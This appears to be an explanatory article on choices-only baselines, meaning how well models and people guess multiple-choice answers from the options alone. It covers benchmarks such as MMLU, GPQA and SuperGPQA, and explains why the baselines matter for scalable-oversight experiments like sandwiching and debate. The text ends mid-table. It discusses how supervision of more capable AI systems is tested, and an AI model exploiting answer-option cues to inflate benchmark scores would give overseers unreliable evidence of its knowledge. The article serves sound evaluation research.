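# Choices-only baselines in multiple-choice expert question sets

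## What a choices-only baseline measures and why oversight experiments need one

A choices-only baseline is the accuracy that a model or a person reaches on a multiple-choice test when they see the answer options but not the questions. If the options give no hint of which one is correct, this accuracy should be close to chance, but on many published tests it is well above. This matters to anyone who ranks language models by such tests, and it matters most to researchers in scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Their experiments often use multiple-choice questions from expert fields and rely on the assumption that a layperson cannot answer those questions without help.

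### Items, keys and chance

A multiple-choice item has a stem, which is the question itself, and a list of options. One option is the key, the answer that the test's makers marked as correct. The others are distractors, wrong answers that ought to look plausible to someone who does not know the material. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, print a small item from high-school mathematics that shows what removing the stem does (the wording is slightly changed):

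| Full item | Choices-only version |
|---|---|
| How many whole numbers does the list 25, 26, …, 100 contain? | *(no stem)* |
| (A) 75 (B) 76 (C) 22 (D) 23 | (A) 75 (B) 76 (C) 22 (D) 23 |

A solver who sees the stem subtracts 25 from 100, adds one to count both ends, and picks 76. Someone who sees only the four options can still narrow them down. The numbers form two neighbouring pairs, as options tend to when the test writer expects an off-by-one error, so the missing question probably involves counting. People who miscount a range usually come out one short, so the larger number in each pair is more likely to be right. That leaves 76 and 23, and guessing between them is right half the time, compared with a quarter of the time when guessing among all four.

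Choices-only accuracy is the share of items on which a guesser who sees only the options picks the correct answer. The chance level is the accuracy of blind guessing, which is one divided by the number of options, or 25% with four. When items have different numbers of options, the chance level is the average of that fraction over all N items, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{n_i}$, where $n_i$ is the number of options in item i. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is nominally a ten-option test, but 17% of its items have fewer than ten options, so blind guessing should score about 11% rather than 10%.

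Chance is a weak comparison because it describes a guesser who reads nothing. Always picking the letter that is most often correct does better than chance if the correct answers cluster under one letter. Researchers call the resulting score the majority baseline, but this strategy also ignores the wording of the options. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) compared choices-only prompts with the majority baseline, and the prompts beat it in 11 of 12 pairings of model and dataset.

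Suppose a model scores 60% on a four-option test, and a model shown only the options scores 45%. The first model is 35 points above chance but only 15 above the choices-only baseline. Those 15 points may understate its knowledge, because it may know the answers to some questions that can also be guessed from the options. The baseline shows how much of the score the options *could* explain. It also depends on the model used to measure it. If a weak model scores at chance when shown only the options, that is weak evidence that a stronger model would too.

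### Where the test came from

The method comes from natural language inference, a task in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false, or leaves it open. The label describes a relation between the sentences, so a system that reads only the hypothesis should do no better than always choosing the most common label.

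Two groups checked this in 2018. In one of the studies, *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained an off-the-shelf text classifier on hypotheses alone. It correctly labelled 67.0% of the test set of SNLI, a large Stanford collection, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. The classifier could do this because the crowd workers who produced the data fell into habits. They read an image caption and wrote three sentences, one true, one possibly true and one false. In the false sentences they tended to use words like "nobody" and "never". In the possibly true ones they tended to add a motive, so a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks became a sentence in which she sells them to support her family. The possibly true sentences also tended to be longer.

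Gururangan and colleagues then examined how this had affected published scores. They split the test items by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had got them right, and compared how three strong inference models that read both sentences did on each group. The best model scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. On one of those six, which other researchers had converted from linguistic annotations, it reached 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published system at the time. On the other four datasets, it learned nothing useful and defaulted to the most common label. Leakage therefore seems to depend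 on the particular dataset, not just the task format. Poliak and colleagues found no simple rule for predicting leakage from how a dataset was built, although the largest relative gains came on the two datasets for which people had written new hypotheses. They asked researchers to report the baseline routinely for future datasets. Researchers still use it. For example, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) includes a hypothesis-only model.

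Poliak and colleagues took their idea from the Story Cloze task, which is close to multiple choice. A system reads a four-sentence story and chooses between two endings. In 2017 Schwartz and colleagues had obtained the best result at the time with a simple classifier that used the writing style of the endings and not the story. This amounts to a choices-only test, with the story as the stem and the endings as the options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), which applies the test to 12 language models, cites Richardson and Sabharwal (2020) for the choices-only setting in question answering. Earlier work had trained a classifier on partial inputs. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger instead prompted existing language models with a handful of solved examples, with the stems removed, and asked for the letter of an option.

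### Sandwiching and debate

Oversight researchers want to know how people could supervise a system that outperforms them, but if no one can check the system's answers, no one can tell whether the supervision worked. To get around this, Ajeya Cotra proposed a method called sandwiching in 2021. It uses a task on which a model's ability lies between that of ordinary people and that of experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then mark the result. In Cotra's example, non-clinicians try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, and clinicians judge the outcome.

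Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into an experiment with two simplifications. Participants talked to the model in a chat window instead of retraining it, and the answer key of an existing test replaced the experts. Using an existing answer key makes the work far cheaper, which explains why multiple-choice sets are so common in this field.

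Debate is one technique that a sandwiching experiment can test. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) originally proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and that a human judge then decide which of them gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human debaters argued for two rival answers to a question about a story. The debaters had the full text, while the judge had the question, the two options and whatever short quotations the debaters revealed. In the control condition, called consultancy, a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which also used this design, human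 judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before debate to 57.6% after it.

Both designs need questions that experts can answer and non-experts cannot. The experts supply a trustworthy reference, and the non-experts' ignorance is what the technique has to overcome. Bowman and colleagues excluded one of their five participants on the exam questions, who scored 84% without the model against 57% for the other four, because the result probably broke the assumption that participants lack the relevant knowledge.

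The questions behind the 57% figure came from a four-option test on which Hendrycks and colleagues had measured crowd workers at 34.5%. The difference is presumably due in part to care and general education, but some of it may come from skill at picking up cues from the wording of the options. Without a choices-only run on the same items, we can't tell how much. This matters because a judge who can identify the correct answer that way can side with the honest debater without weighing the arguments.

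### Four question sets

Four benchmarks come up repeatedly in this work. They differ in who wrote the distractors, the part of an item most likely to be flawed.

Hendrycks and colleagues assembled MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam, so the stems and distractors come from many exam writers. The expert score is less certain than it looks, because Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th percentile of real test-takers where they had such figures and made an educated guess where they did not.

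For MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues removed 5,886 MMLU items that more than four of eight small models had answered correctly, and added science and mathematics problems from three other collections. They then used GPT-4-Turbo to write distractors that brought each item up to ten options. Human reviewers removed new distractors that turned out to be correct, which left some items with fewer than ten. In a ten-option item inherited from MMLU, the key and three distractors come from the original exam, and the other six distractors come from a language model. Mixing sources this way is always a risk, because any difference in style between the two helps distinguish the key from the six model-written distractors.

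GPQA, the "Google-proof" set, comes closest to what an oversight experiment needs. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its questions. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) report in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* that skilled non-experts scored 34%, even with open web access and an average of more than half an hour spent on each question. Experts scored 65%, or 74% after discounting questions they later identified as flawed.

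GPQA Diamond, the best-known part of GPQA, keeps the 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong. That filter probably removes some questions whose options give away the answer, since non-experts would have tended to get those right. It does nothing about cues that only a model would notice. The original non-experts also score lower on Diamond than a new group would, because the questions were selected partly for their wrong answers. The answer keys are good but not perfect. When *FindTheFlaws* (2025) adapted Diamond for oversight research, it marked seven of the 198 questions as unreliable because its expert validators disagreed with the question writers.

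*SuperGPQA* (2025) covers a much wider range of subjects, with questions from 285 graduate disciplines. People who had or were working towards a PhD chose the source problems, and university students rewrote them as multiple-choice items. Language models drafted distractors for the students to check, and the project found that the students did not judge them very accurately.

| Question set | Items | Options per item | Chance level | Source of the distractors | Non-experts | Experts |
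|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15,908 | 4 | 25% | Original exam writers | 34.5% | 89.8% (estimate) |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 9.47 on average | about 11% | Exam writers and GPT-4-Turbo | – | – |
| GPQA | 448 | 4 | 25% | Domain experts | 34% | 65% |
| SuperGPQA | 26,529 | 9.67 on average | 10–11% | Source material, students and language models | – | – |

The headline results for MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA are model scores, so an experimenter using either set will probably have to measure both groups of people from scratch. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) describes MMLU as too easy for frontier models. On GPQA Diamond, Zollicoffer and colleagues note that frontier models have improved substantially on the 39% that GPT-4 scored when the set was released. A sandwiching experiment on MMLU or GPQA Diamond may therefore need an older or deliberately weakened model, so that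 the model scores below the experts.

### Three things that resemble choices-only success

A model may favour a letter or a position in the list regardless of what the options say. If it favours A, and A is the correct answer more often than the other letters, it beats chance without using the text. Shuffling the options distinguishes this preference from reliance on cues in the wording, because a model that relies on a cue follows the option to its new position instead of staying with A.

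Memorisation is harder to rule out. A model that saw the item in training may recall the answer, and MMLU's questions came from the open web. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for auditing multiple-choice tests, treats this as a separate fault from shortcuts and checks for it by searching the web for each item. The 2024 study by Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger used prompts that only a model with the item in memory could answer. They gave the question with the correct answer repeated as all four options, with four blank options, or with no options, and asked for the letter. These prompts beat the majority baseline only once, and barely. This is decent evidence against rote recall of letters, but weaker evidence against a model recognising the original set of four options and remembering which one was right, because none of the prompts shows that set.

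Reading tests add another source of confusion because their items include a passage as well as a question. Removing only the passage is a different experiment from removing both. Michael and colleagues' judges saw the question and options without the passage, and in 91% of debates they began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. This suggests that the question and options together gave them little to go on. But these probabilities measure how confident the judges felt, and judges who expect a debate have little reason to study the options closely beforehand. A choices-only test would also have withheld the question and counted how often forced guesses were correct.

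## Running a choices-only test on language models

Researchers run choices-only tests on language models in two ways. In a prompted probe, they give an existing model the options without the stem and ask it to pick one. In a trained probe, they first train a model on other items from the same question set, also without the stems, so that it can learn what the keys in that set tend to look like. Prompting requires no training or spare items. But each method can detect cues that the other misses, so a low score on one does not show that a question set is free of such cues.

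### How to prompt a model without the question

The prompt has to make clear that the question is missing on purpose, because otherwise some models decline to answer. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* uses a prompt that explains that only the choices are available and asks the model to use "any strategy necessary" to find the correct letter. The paper compares this prompt with the standard multiple-choice prompt in Inspect, an evaluation library from the UK AI Security Institute. With reasoning on, GPT-5 Mini scored 49.2% on MMLU with the paper's prompt and 44.5% with the standard one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 45.3% and 41.9%. Most of the drop came from models declining to answer.

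Smaller changes in wording matter less. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested five phrasings on 400 questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges. One phrasing left out the word "legal", and another described the task as guessing. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 ranged from 46.3% to 52.4%, and that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 31.0% to 34.3%. Amazon's Nova Pro, which seems unable to infer answers from these options alone, stayed near 25% throughout. Phrasing can shift a score by several points, but in this test it did not change which models beat chance.

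**Solved examples.** A few-shot prompt begins with solved items, and a zero-shot prompt has none. Balepur and colleagues (2024) used five examples per subject on MMLU and up to 25 on other tests, with the correct letters balanced so that the examples did not favour one position. Examples show the model what form the answer should take, which older models needed. They also show it keys and distractors from the same question set, and it may pick up a cue from these. For an oversight experiment, a zero-shot prompt is the closer match because participants won't have seen solved items.

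**Order of the options.** Some models have an extreme preference for one position. On Ovcharov's exam questions, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B answered A 92% of the time. The key was at A in 29% of the items, so the model scored 29.2%, which looks like a small leak. To check, Ovcharov calculated what each model's position habit would earn on its own:

$$\text{habit score} = \sum_j q_j\, g_j$$

Here $q_j$ is the share of the model's answers that pick position j, and $g_j$ is the share of items whose key is in that position. For Llama this comes to 28.7%, which leaves half a percentage point that the text of the options could explain.

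A cleaner method is to show each item four times, with the key in a different position each time. If a model ignores the text, its accuracies for the four positions must add up to 100%, so their average is 25%, however strongly it favours some positions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 12.2% of items right with the key in first place and 65.0% with the key in last place. Its average over all four positions was about 36%, so it was using the text of the options as well as favouring the end of the list. This method takes four times as many queries. If each item is instead shuffled once at random, the expected score of a model that ignores the text is also 25%, with a bit more noise.

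When a model's answer has no usable letter, an experimenter can count it as wrong, leave it out, or give it the credit a blind guess would earn. Balepur and colleagues gave such answers 0.25 on four-option items, reasoning that a strange prompt had probably confused the model, and found that counting them as wrong did not change their conclusions. Ovcharov left them out, which is harmless when there are few but can inflate the score of a model that answers only when it has spotted a cue. Guess credit seems the best default, provided the experimenter also reports how many answers received it.

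Sometimes the set-up causes the missing answers. DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, gave no letter on 18% of Ovcharov's items under a limit of 2,048 tokens (word fragments), but on only 1.5% under 4,096. For another model, Pixtral Large, 67 of 71 missing answers were server overload errors that the software had logged as empty replies. The raw replies are worth keeping because they can help identify such faults.

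**Reasoning.** Where a model allows it, the experimenter should run the test both with and without step-by-step reasoning. *Test-Time Reasoners* set the reasoning effort to "none" and then "medium" for models with such a setting, and used two prompts for the others. Reasoning can't be turned off in some models, including DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5.6, so the experimenter can report only the condition with reasoning.

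Ovcharov ran two Claude models a second time through a different provider, with the same prompt and settings. Each model chose the same letter in both runs on only 93% to 95% of the items, but its overall score changed by no more than 0.2 points. A set's overall score is therefore much more stable than the result on any single item. Taking a majority vote among several models can make the item results more stable. Balepur and colleagues did this in *BenchMarker* with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

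An older method uses the model's probabilities instead of asking it to choose an answer. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) computed the probability a model assigned to the text of each option without the question, and took the most probable option as the answer. This works for models that cannot follow instructions, but it tests only whether the correct option is the most probable text. It cannot capture a strategy such as comparing the options with one another.

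### Results from 2024 and 2025

In 2024, Balepur and colleagues published the first results from prompting current-style language models with only the choices. They tested LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and the much smaller Phi-2 on three question sets: MMLU; ARC, a collection of school science questions; and HellaSwag, in which the solver picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and question set. The largest lead was 33 points, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5% without seeing the description. Among the three sizes of LLaMA-2 tested, the larger ones scored higher. A follow-up in which the models judged one option at a time suggested that they often benefited from comparing the options.

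The memorisation controls in that study found little sign of rote recall. But they would not detect it in a model that had trained on shuffled copies of the items, or one that had learned to associate a set of options with the correct answer.

Ovcharov tried a control that comes closer to testing this second possibility. The judges' exam and its answer key had been public since July 2024, so newer models could well have been trained on them. Ovcharov hid one distractor and asked the model to reproduce it word for word. Knowledge of the law doesn't reveal how a wrong answer is worded, so a close match suggests that the model was trained on the item. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the distractor almost verbatim on 8.6% of 406 items, and GPT-5.4 did so on 6.4%, so there probably was some exposure. But neither model did better in the choices-only test on the items whose distractors it could reproduce.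 This is decent evidence against recall as the main explanation, but the margins of error were about 17 to 19 points either way, so it is weak evidence against a small contribution.

In 2025, *Test-Time Reasoners* extended the test to 12 newer models and 1,000 random items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. Every model scored well above chance. The highest score that the researchers single out is GPT-5's 55.7% on ARC. They give exact figures for six of the models on ARC and MMLU:

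| Model | ARC, no reasoning | ARC, reasoning | MMLU, no reasoning | MMLU, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3% | 48.4% | 41.7% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 40.4% |

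Chance is about 25% in every column. Reasoning significantly improved choices-only scores in 15 of the 36 pairings of model and question set, compared with 25 of 36 (27 in the paper's introduction) when models saw the full item. Giving GPT-5 Mini more time to reason made its reasoning much longer but raised its choices-only score only slightly. This makes sense if most of the cues are either visible at once or absent, because a model that can't see the question can't use the extra time to work out the answer and soon runs out of things to check.

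The SuperGPQA results are more troubling. Without reasoning, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about the same with the question stem as without it. The researchers conclude that these models' ordinary scores on SuperGPQA may come from cues in the options. That is possible, but equal totals don't establish it, because the models may have got different items right in the two conditions. Many of the questions are at graduate level, and a model that answers without reasoning may be unable to use the stem. An item-by-item comparison would help show which explanation is right. When the three models were free to reason, the gap between their two scores widened noticeably, so the stem contains information they can use. Either way, a SuperGPQA score from a model that doesn't reason is poor evidence that it knows the subject.

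### Models released in 2026

Ovcharov's study is the main source of choices-only scores for 2026 models. It uses a Ukrainian law exam with 11,990 four-option items and doesn't cover any of the four question sets that oversight researchers use most. Ovcharov first removed the items that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually guess from the options, about a third of the total, and then tested 18 other models on the remaining 8,128. The table shows six of those models.

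| Model | Choices-only accuracy | Habit score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |

Only the top four models gained much from the options. The other 14 scored within about three points of their habit score. These results cover only the items left after the easiest to guess were removed. On a sample of 200 removed items, GPT-5.6 scored 78.9%. Weighting its scores on the remaining and removed items by the size of each group gives roughly 60% on the whole exam without seeing the questions.

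An experimenter who had tested only mid-range models on these 8,128 items would have called them clean. The test therefore needs a model at least as capable as the strongest one in the planned experiment, and has to be repeated when a stronger model comes out.

Reasoning does not explain why GPT-5.6 did so much better than the others. DeepSeek R1 also reasons before it answers, but scored close to chance. When Ovcharov told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to think step by step on a sample of 400 items, its choices-only accuracy went from 34.3% to 38.8%, which could be noise. The same instruction raised its accuracy on the full items from 73.8% to 80.5%, a much clearer gain. These results fit the pattern that *Test-Time Reasoners* found in the 2025 models.

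The format of the options made a large difference. Ovcharov gave the same test to GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,655 items from LEXam, a set of Swiss university law exams. The options in these items are combinations such as "i and iii", which refer to statements listed in the question. Both models scored 22.8%, slightly below chance. Each option in the Ukrainian exam is a statement about the law, which a model that knows the law can judge without the question. Most options in MMLU and GPQA also have content of their own, so they are more like those in the Ukrainian exam.

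*From Small to Large* (2026) asked twelve current models to reconstruct hidden medical questions from their four answer options, and the strongest recovered about 25% of them. This measures question inference, so it can't be used as a choices-only accuracy.

### How to train a probe

A prompted model has to rely on what it already knows about tests and about the subject. A trained probe can also learn the quirks of one question set, such as the style of a particular author or of the language model that wrote the distractors. The procedure is as follows:

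1. Remove the stems and shuffle the options within each item.
2. Divide the items into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a model on the training part to name the key, and use a slice of that part to choose settings such as the learning rate.
4. Score the model once on the test part.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained on a question set's own training items where it had them. Otherwise they split the test items at random into two halves, trained on one and scored on the other. Half of a few hundred items is not much to train on, so cross-validation is a better use of a small set. The experimenter divides the items into, say, five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been tested once, so that every item gets a prediction from a model that did not train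 on it.

The training and test parts must not share items, and near-copies are easy to overlook. Repeated answers are a subtler problem. Mantha (2026), in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, used a large set of Indian medical entrance questions in which 134,416 training items had only 65,649 different correct answers. Picking the option that had most often been correct in training scored 28.1% on the test items, against 25.0% by chance. A model trained on the set can exploit this leak, but a layperson in an experiment can't, because they haven't seen the training items. To prevent the leak, the experimenter can put all items with the same correct answer into the same part.

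Mantha also ran a shuffled-question control, which tests whether a model trained on full items has learned to pick keys from the options alone. The model gets each set of options with the stem of some other item. If it were relying only on the options, it would still beat chance. In 44 runs, Mantha's models averaged 24.2% with the wrong stems, while almost all of them were well above chance with the right ones. So they were relying on the match between question and answer.

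Even so, the options contained some information about the answers, since the simple frequency rule beat chance on the same question set. The models just didn't depend on it. A wrong stem may also pull a model towards a wrong option, which a missing stem can't do. The shuffled-question control is useful for deciding whether a model's ordinary score reflects cues in the options, but finding out whether those cues exist still requires training and testing a probe without any stems.

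A trained probe that scores at chance may have failed to learn. Chandak and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model of an older type, and it did about as well as their main model on MMLU. On the ten-option sets MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, it never learned the task and stayed at the baseline, although those sets contained plenty of cues that their main model could use. Training settings also affect accuracy. In Mantha's experiments with full items, lowering the learning rate raised one model's accuracy from 37.5% to 45.3%. A good precaution is to plant an artificial cue, such as a full stop at the end of every key, and check that the probe detects it.

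### What trained probes have found

The main model that Chandak and colleagues trained was Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about four billion parameters. They reported these scores on items that it had not trained on:

| Question set | Chance level | Trained choices-only accuracy | Points above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 14 |
| MMLU-Pro | about 11% | 41% | 30 |
| SuperGPQA | 10–11% | 34% | about 24 |
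| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 33 |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 68 |
| MMMU-Pro | about 10% | 51% | about 41 |

TruthfulQA v2 tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. MMMU-Pro has questions about images, and the probe saw neither the image nor the question.

The MMLU-Pro row is the most useful for oversight researchers, because the benchmark was meant as a harder replacement for MMLU. It has ten options instead of four, which more than halves the chance level, yet the trained model scored slightly higher on it than on MMLU. Chandak and colleagues suspect that the model-written distractors are the cause. SuperGPQA also has some model-written distractors and fits the same pattern.

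Training made a big difference on MMLU-Pro. Without it, the same Qwen3-4B scored only 23% when prompted with just the options. That is about twice the chance level but 18 points below its trained score. An experimenter who only prompted this small model would have missed more than half of the above-chance accuracy it could reach from the options.

GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of HellaSwag built by other researchers, is a more extreme case. Without the question, prompted models scored lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained probe scored higher, at 93% compared with 87%. The corrections either left in the cues that models learn only through training or made those cues more consistent.

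Training does not always beat prompting. On MMLU, the trained Qwen3-4B scored 39%, while GPT-5 Mini reached 49.2% with a prompt alone (on a different sample of items). In their 2024 study, Balepur and colleagues found that the better method depended on the dataset. They trained T5, an older and weaker model, on options alone. It scored 72.1% on HellaSwag, compared with 58.5% for a prompted LLaMA-2, but on ARC it stayed close to the majority baseline, which the prompted models had beaten. This is probably because HellaSwag's distractors came from a language model and differ in style from the human-written keys, and a weak model can learn that difference from examples. On ARC, recognizing which option looks like a correct answer probably takes some knowledge of science. Expert question sets may well have both kinds of leak, so it is sensible to prompt the strongest available model and also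 train a smaller one.

### Why every score is a lower bound

A choices-only probe measures how well one particular guesser does from the options alone. Another guesser might do better, and the mathematics for two options makes this precise.

Suppose that every item has two options and that they appear in random order. The guesser sees a pair of texts, x. Let P(x) be the probability of seeing that pair when the key comes first, and Q(x) the probability of seeing it when the key comes second. Both orders are equally likely, so the best strategy is to answer "first" whenever P(x) is larger than Q(x) and "second" otherwise. The accuracy of this strategy is

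$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_x \max\{P(x),Q(x)\} = \frac{1+\mathrm{TV}}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{TV}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

The two sides are equal because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their absolute difference, and because P and Q each add up to 1. TV is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is 0 when the pairs are distributed the same way wherever the key is, and 1 when the key can be identified from every pair.

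A real probe answers "first" for some collection of pairs, A, which may not be the best one. Its accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}P(A)+\frac{1}{2}\bigl(1-Q(A)\bigr)=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{P(A)-Q(A)}{2}.$$

For any A, P(A) − Q(A) is at most TV, so no probe can have an expected accuracy above (1 + TV)/2, and most will have a lower one.

Suppose the key is the longer option in 70% of items. For a guesser who notices only which option is longer, P and Q are 0.7 and 0.3 when the first option is longer, and 0.3 and 0.7 when the second is. TV is then 0.4, and the best accuracy is 70%. A guesser who also reads the words has at least as much information, so TV for the full text is 0.4 or higher. An observed accuracy also gives a lower bound on TV. TruthfulQA v2 has two options per item, so Qwen3-4B's 83% implies a TV of at least 0.66, apart from sampling error.

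With more than two options, the best guesser still picks the position most likely to hold the key, given everything it sees. The highest possible expected accuracy no longer depends on a single distance between two distributions, but it is still an upper bound on any probe's expected accuracy. Nobody can compute it directly, because that would require the true probabilities of all the texts that might appear as options.

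The bound applies to the accuracy a probe would have over an unlimited supply of similar items. A score from a small sample can be too high by luck, and so can the best score from twenty prompts. Experimenters can avoid the bias from picking the best prompt by choosing it on half of the items and reporting its score on the other half.

Chandak and colleagues describe their scores as lower bounds on the share of items that can be solved without the question, which is true only if lucky guesses count as solutions. A quarter of guesses would be right even if MMLU's options contained no clues, so a score of 39% does not mean that 39% of the items give away their answers. It is safer to conclude that the best possible choices-only accuracy on MMLU is at least 39%, a bound that GPT-5 Mini has since raised to 49.2%.

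The best possible guesser is a very demanding standard for an oversight experiment because it knows everything about the subject and the test writers' habits. A human judge who has never seen the question set will usually do worse. A high choices-only score from a model therefore shows that the answer choices contain information about the correct answer, but not that people can use it.

### What is known about GPQA

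GPQA is the set oversight researchers would most like to know about, and there is little evidence on how well models do on it from the choices alone. Chandak and colleagues note that its makers took explicit measures against choices-only shortcuts, but they don't report a choices-only score for it. Their 34% is for SuperGPQA, which *Test-Time Reasoners* and *BenchMarker* also used. Ovcharov tested neither GPQA nor SuperGPQA.

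SuperGPQA's results are weak evidence about GPQA. If SuperGPQA's leaks come mainly from distractors that language models drafted, GPQA may have far fewer, because experts wrote its distractors. But human question writers also have habits that can give answers away, and models shown only the choices still score well above chance on MMLU's exam questions.

Chandak and colleagues ran the reverse test on GPQA Diamond, keeping the question but removing the options and asking models to write an answer. They used the 126 questions that people had judged specific enough to answer without options. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points across the models. So the options help a model that has the question, perhaps because it can check its answer against the list or rule out the alternatives. The experiment didn't measure how often a model could find the correct answer from the options alone.

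A prompted probe on GPQA Diamond would need few model calls, since the set has only 198 items, but a sample that small leaves a wide margin of error. Training a probe is harder. One possibility is to train on the 250 GPQA items outside Diamond and test on the 198 inside it, though cues that are common in the other 250 may be rarer in Diamond because of how its makers filtered it. A score above chance would still be informative, but a score at chance would be much less so, because 250 items may be too few for a probe to learn from.

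## Testing people who see only the options

No published study appears to have measured how often people guess correctly when they see only the options of MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA or SuperGPQA. Model scores can't replace such a study, so the best evidence comes from educational measurement, where researchers have long studied how people answer without the knowledge or text that a test assumes. People often beat chance in these studies, but their margin depends heavily on who they are and who wrote the items.

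### Test-wiseness

Test-wiseness is educational researchers' term for skill at taking tests. The most quoted definition, by Millman, Bishop and Ebel in 1965, is a person's capacity to use the features of a test, or of the situation in which they take it, to get a high score. They considered it logically independent of subject knowledge. Their list of test-wise habits includes general ones, such as always guessing when wrong answers carry no penalty, and ways of finding clues in the items.

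Some of these clues are in the options alone, and others depend on the stem. WGU Labs' *Test-Taking Savvy Isn't Knowledge*, which reports a small study at Western Governors University, gives the example of a stem that ends in "an" when only one option begins with a vowel. A choices-only test misses such clues, but participants in an oversight experiment see the stem and can use them. People may therefore score at chance when they see only the options and still be able to guess many answers when they also see the stems.

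Later researchers doubted that test-wiseness is independent of knowledge. Rogers and Bateson argued in 1991 that clues help mainly people who already know a little about the subject. Yang (2000), in *Effects of Test-Wiseness upon Performance*, found some support for this among 390 Chinese candidates for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Among the 40 whom Yang asked to think aloud while answering, the test-wise students looked for clues more persistently than the others but also knew more. Yang classed 48% to 64% of the listening and reading items in an official practice test as open to test-wise guessing, so professional test writers don't always prevent it.

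People differ widely in test-wiseness. *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) reported results for 39 new medical students who took two 24-item tests of their ability to use clues. They averaged 64.1% and 65.7%, with a standard deviation of about 14 points. In *Longitudinal Studies of Test-Wiseness* (1974), Crehan, Slakter and Koehler tested 539 school students twice, two years apart, and found that the skill was a stable trait that mostly increased with age. One group's choices-only score may therefore not predict another's well. Less is known about whether training helps. Yang could cite only a few studies of instruction and practice for the TOEFL, and training in this skill was not their main question.

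Question writers are not good at spotting the clues they leave. In *Test‐Wiseness for Teachers and Students*, Carter (1986) gave seventh-grade students a test made to illustrate faulty items and collected their comments on their answers. The students were quite skilled at using the clues, but teachers' comments suggested that they didn't know they were giving any. Having experts review a question set is a poor substitute for trying it on people.

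### Removing the stem or the passage

The WGU Labs study comes closest to a choices-only test of people. Students saw questions written by an AI system, half of them without stems. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) kept the stems but made them meaningless by having language models write questions about invented concepts. The researchers then tried to guess which option the model had marked as correct.

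Older studies used the reading section of the SAT, the US college admissions test. In *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT* (1990), Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues removed the passages but kept the questions. In *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions* (1993), Powers and Wilson did the same with items for a revised version of the test. SAT reading items had five options at the time.

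| Study | What people lacked | People | Items | Chance level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGU Labs | The stem, on half the items | 12 undergraduates | 20 each | 33.3% | 67.1% over all items, with little difference between the halves |
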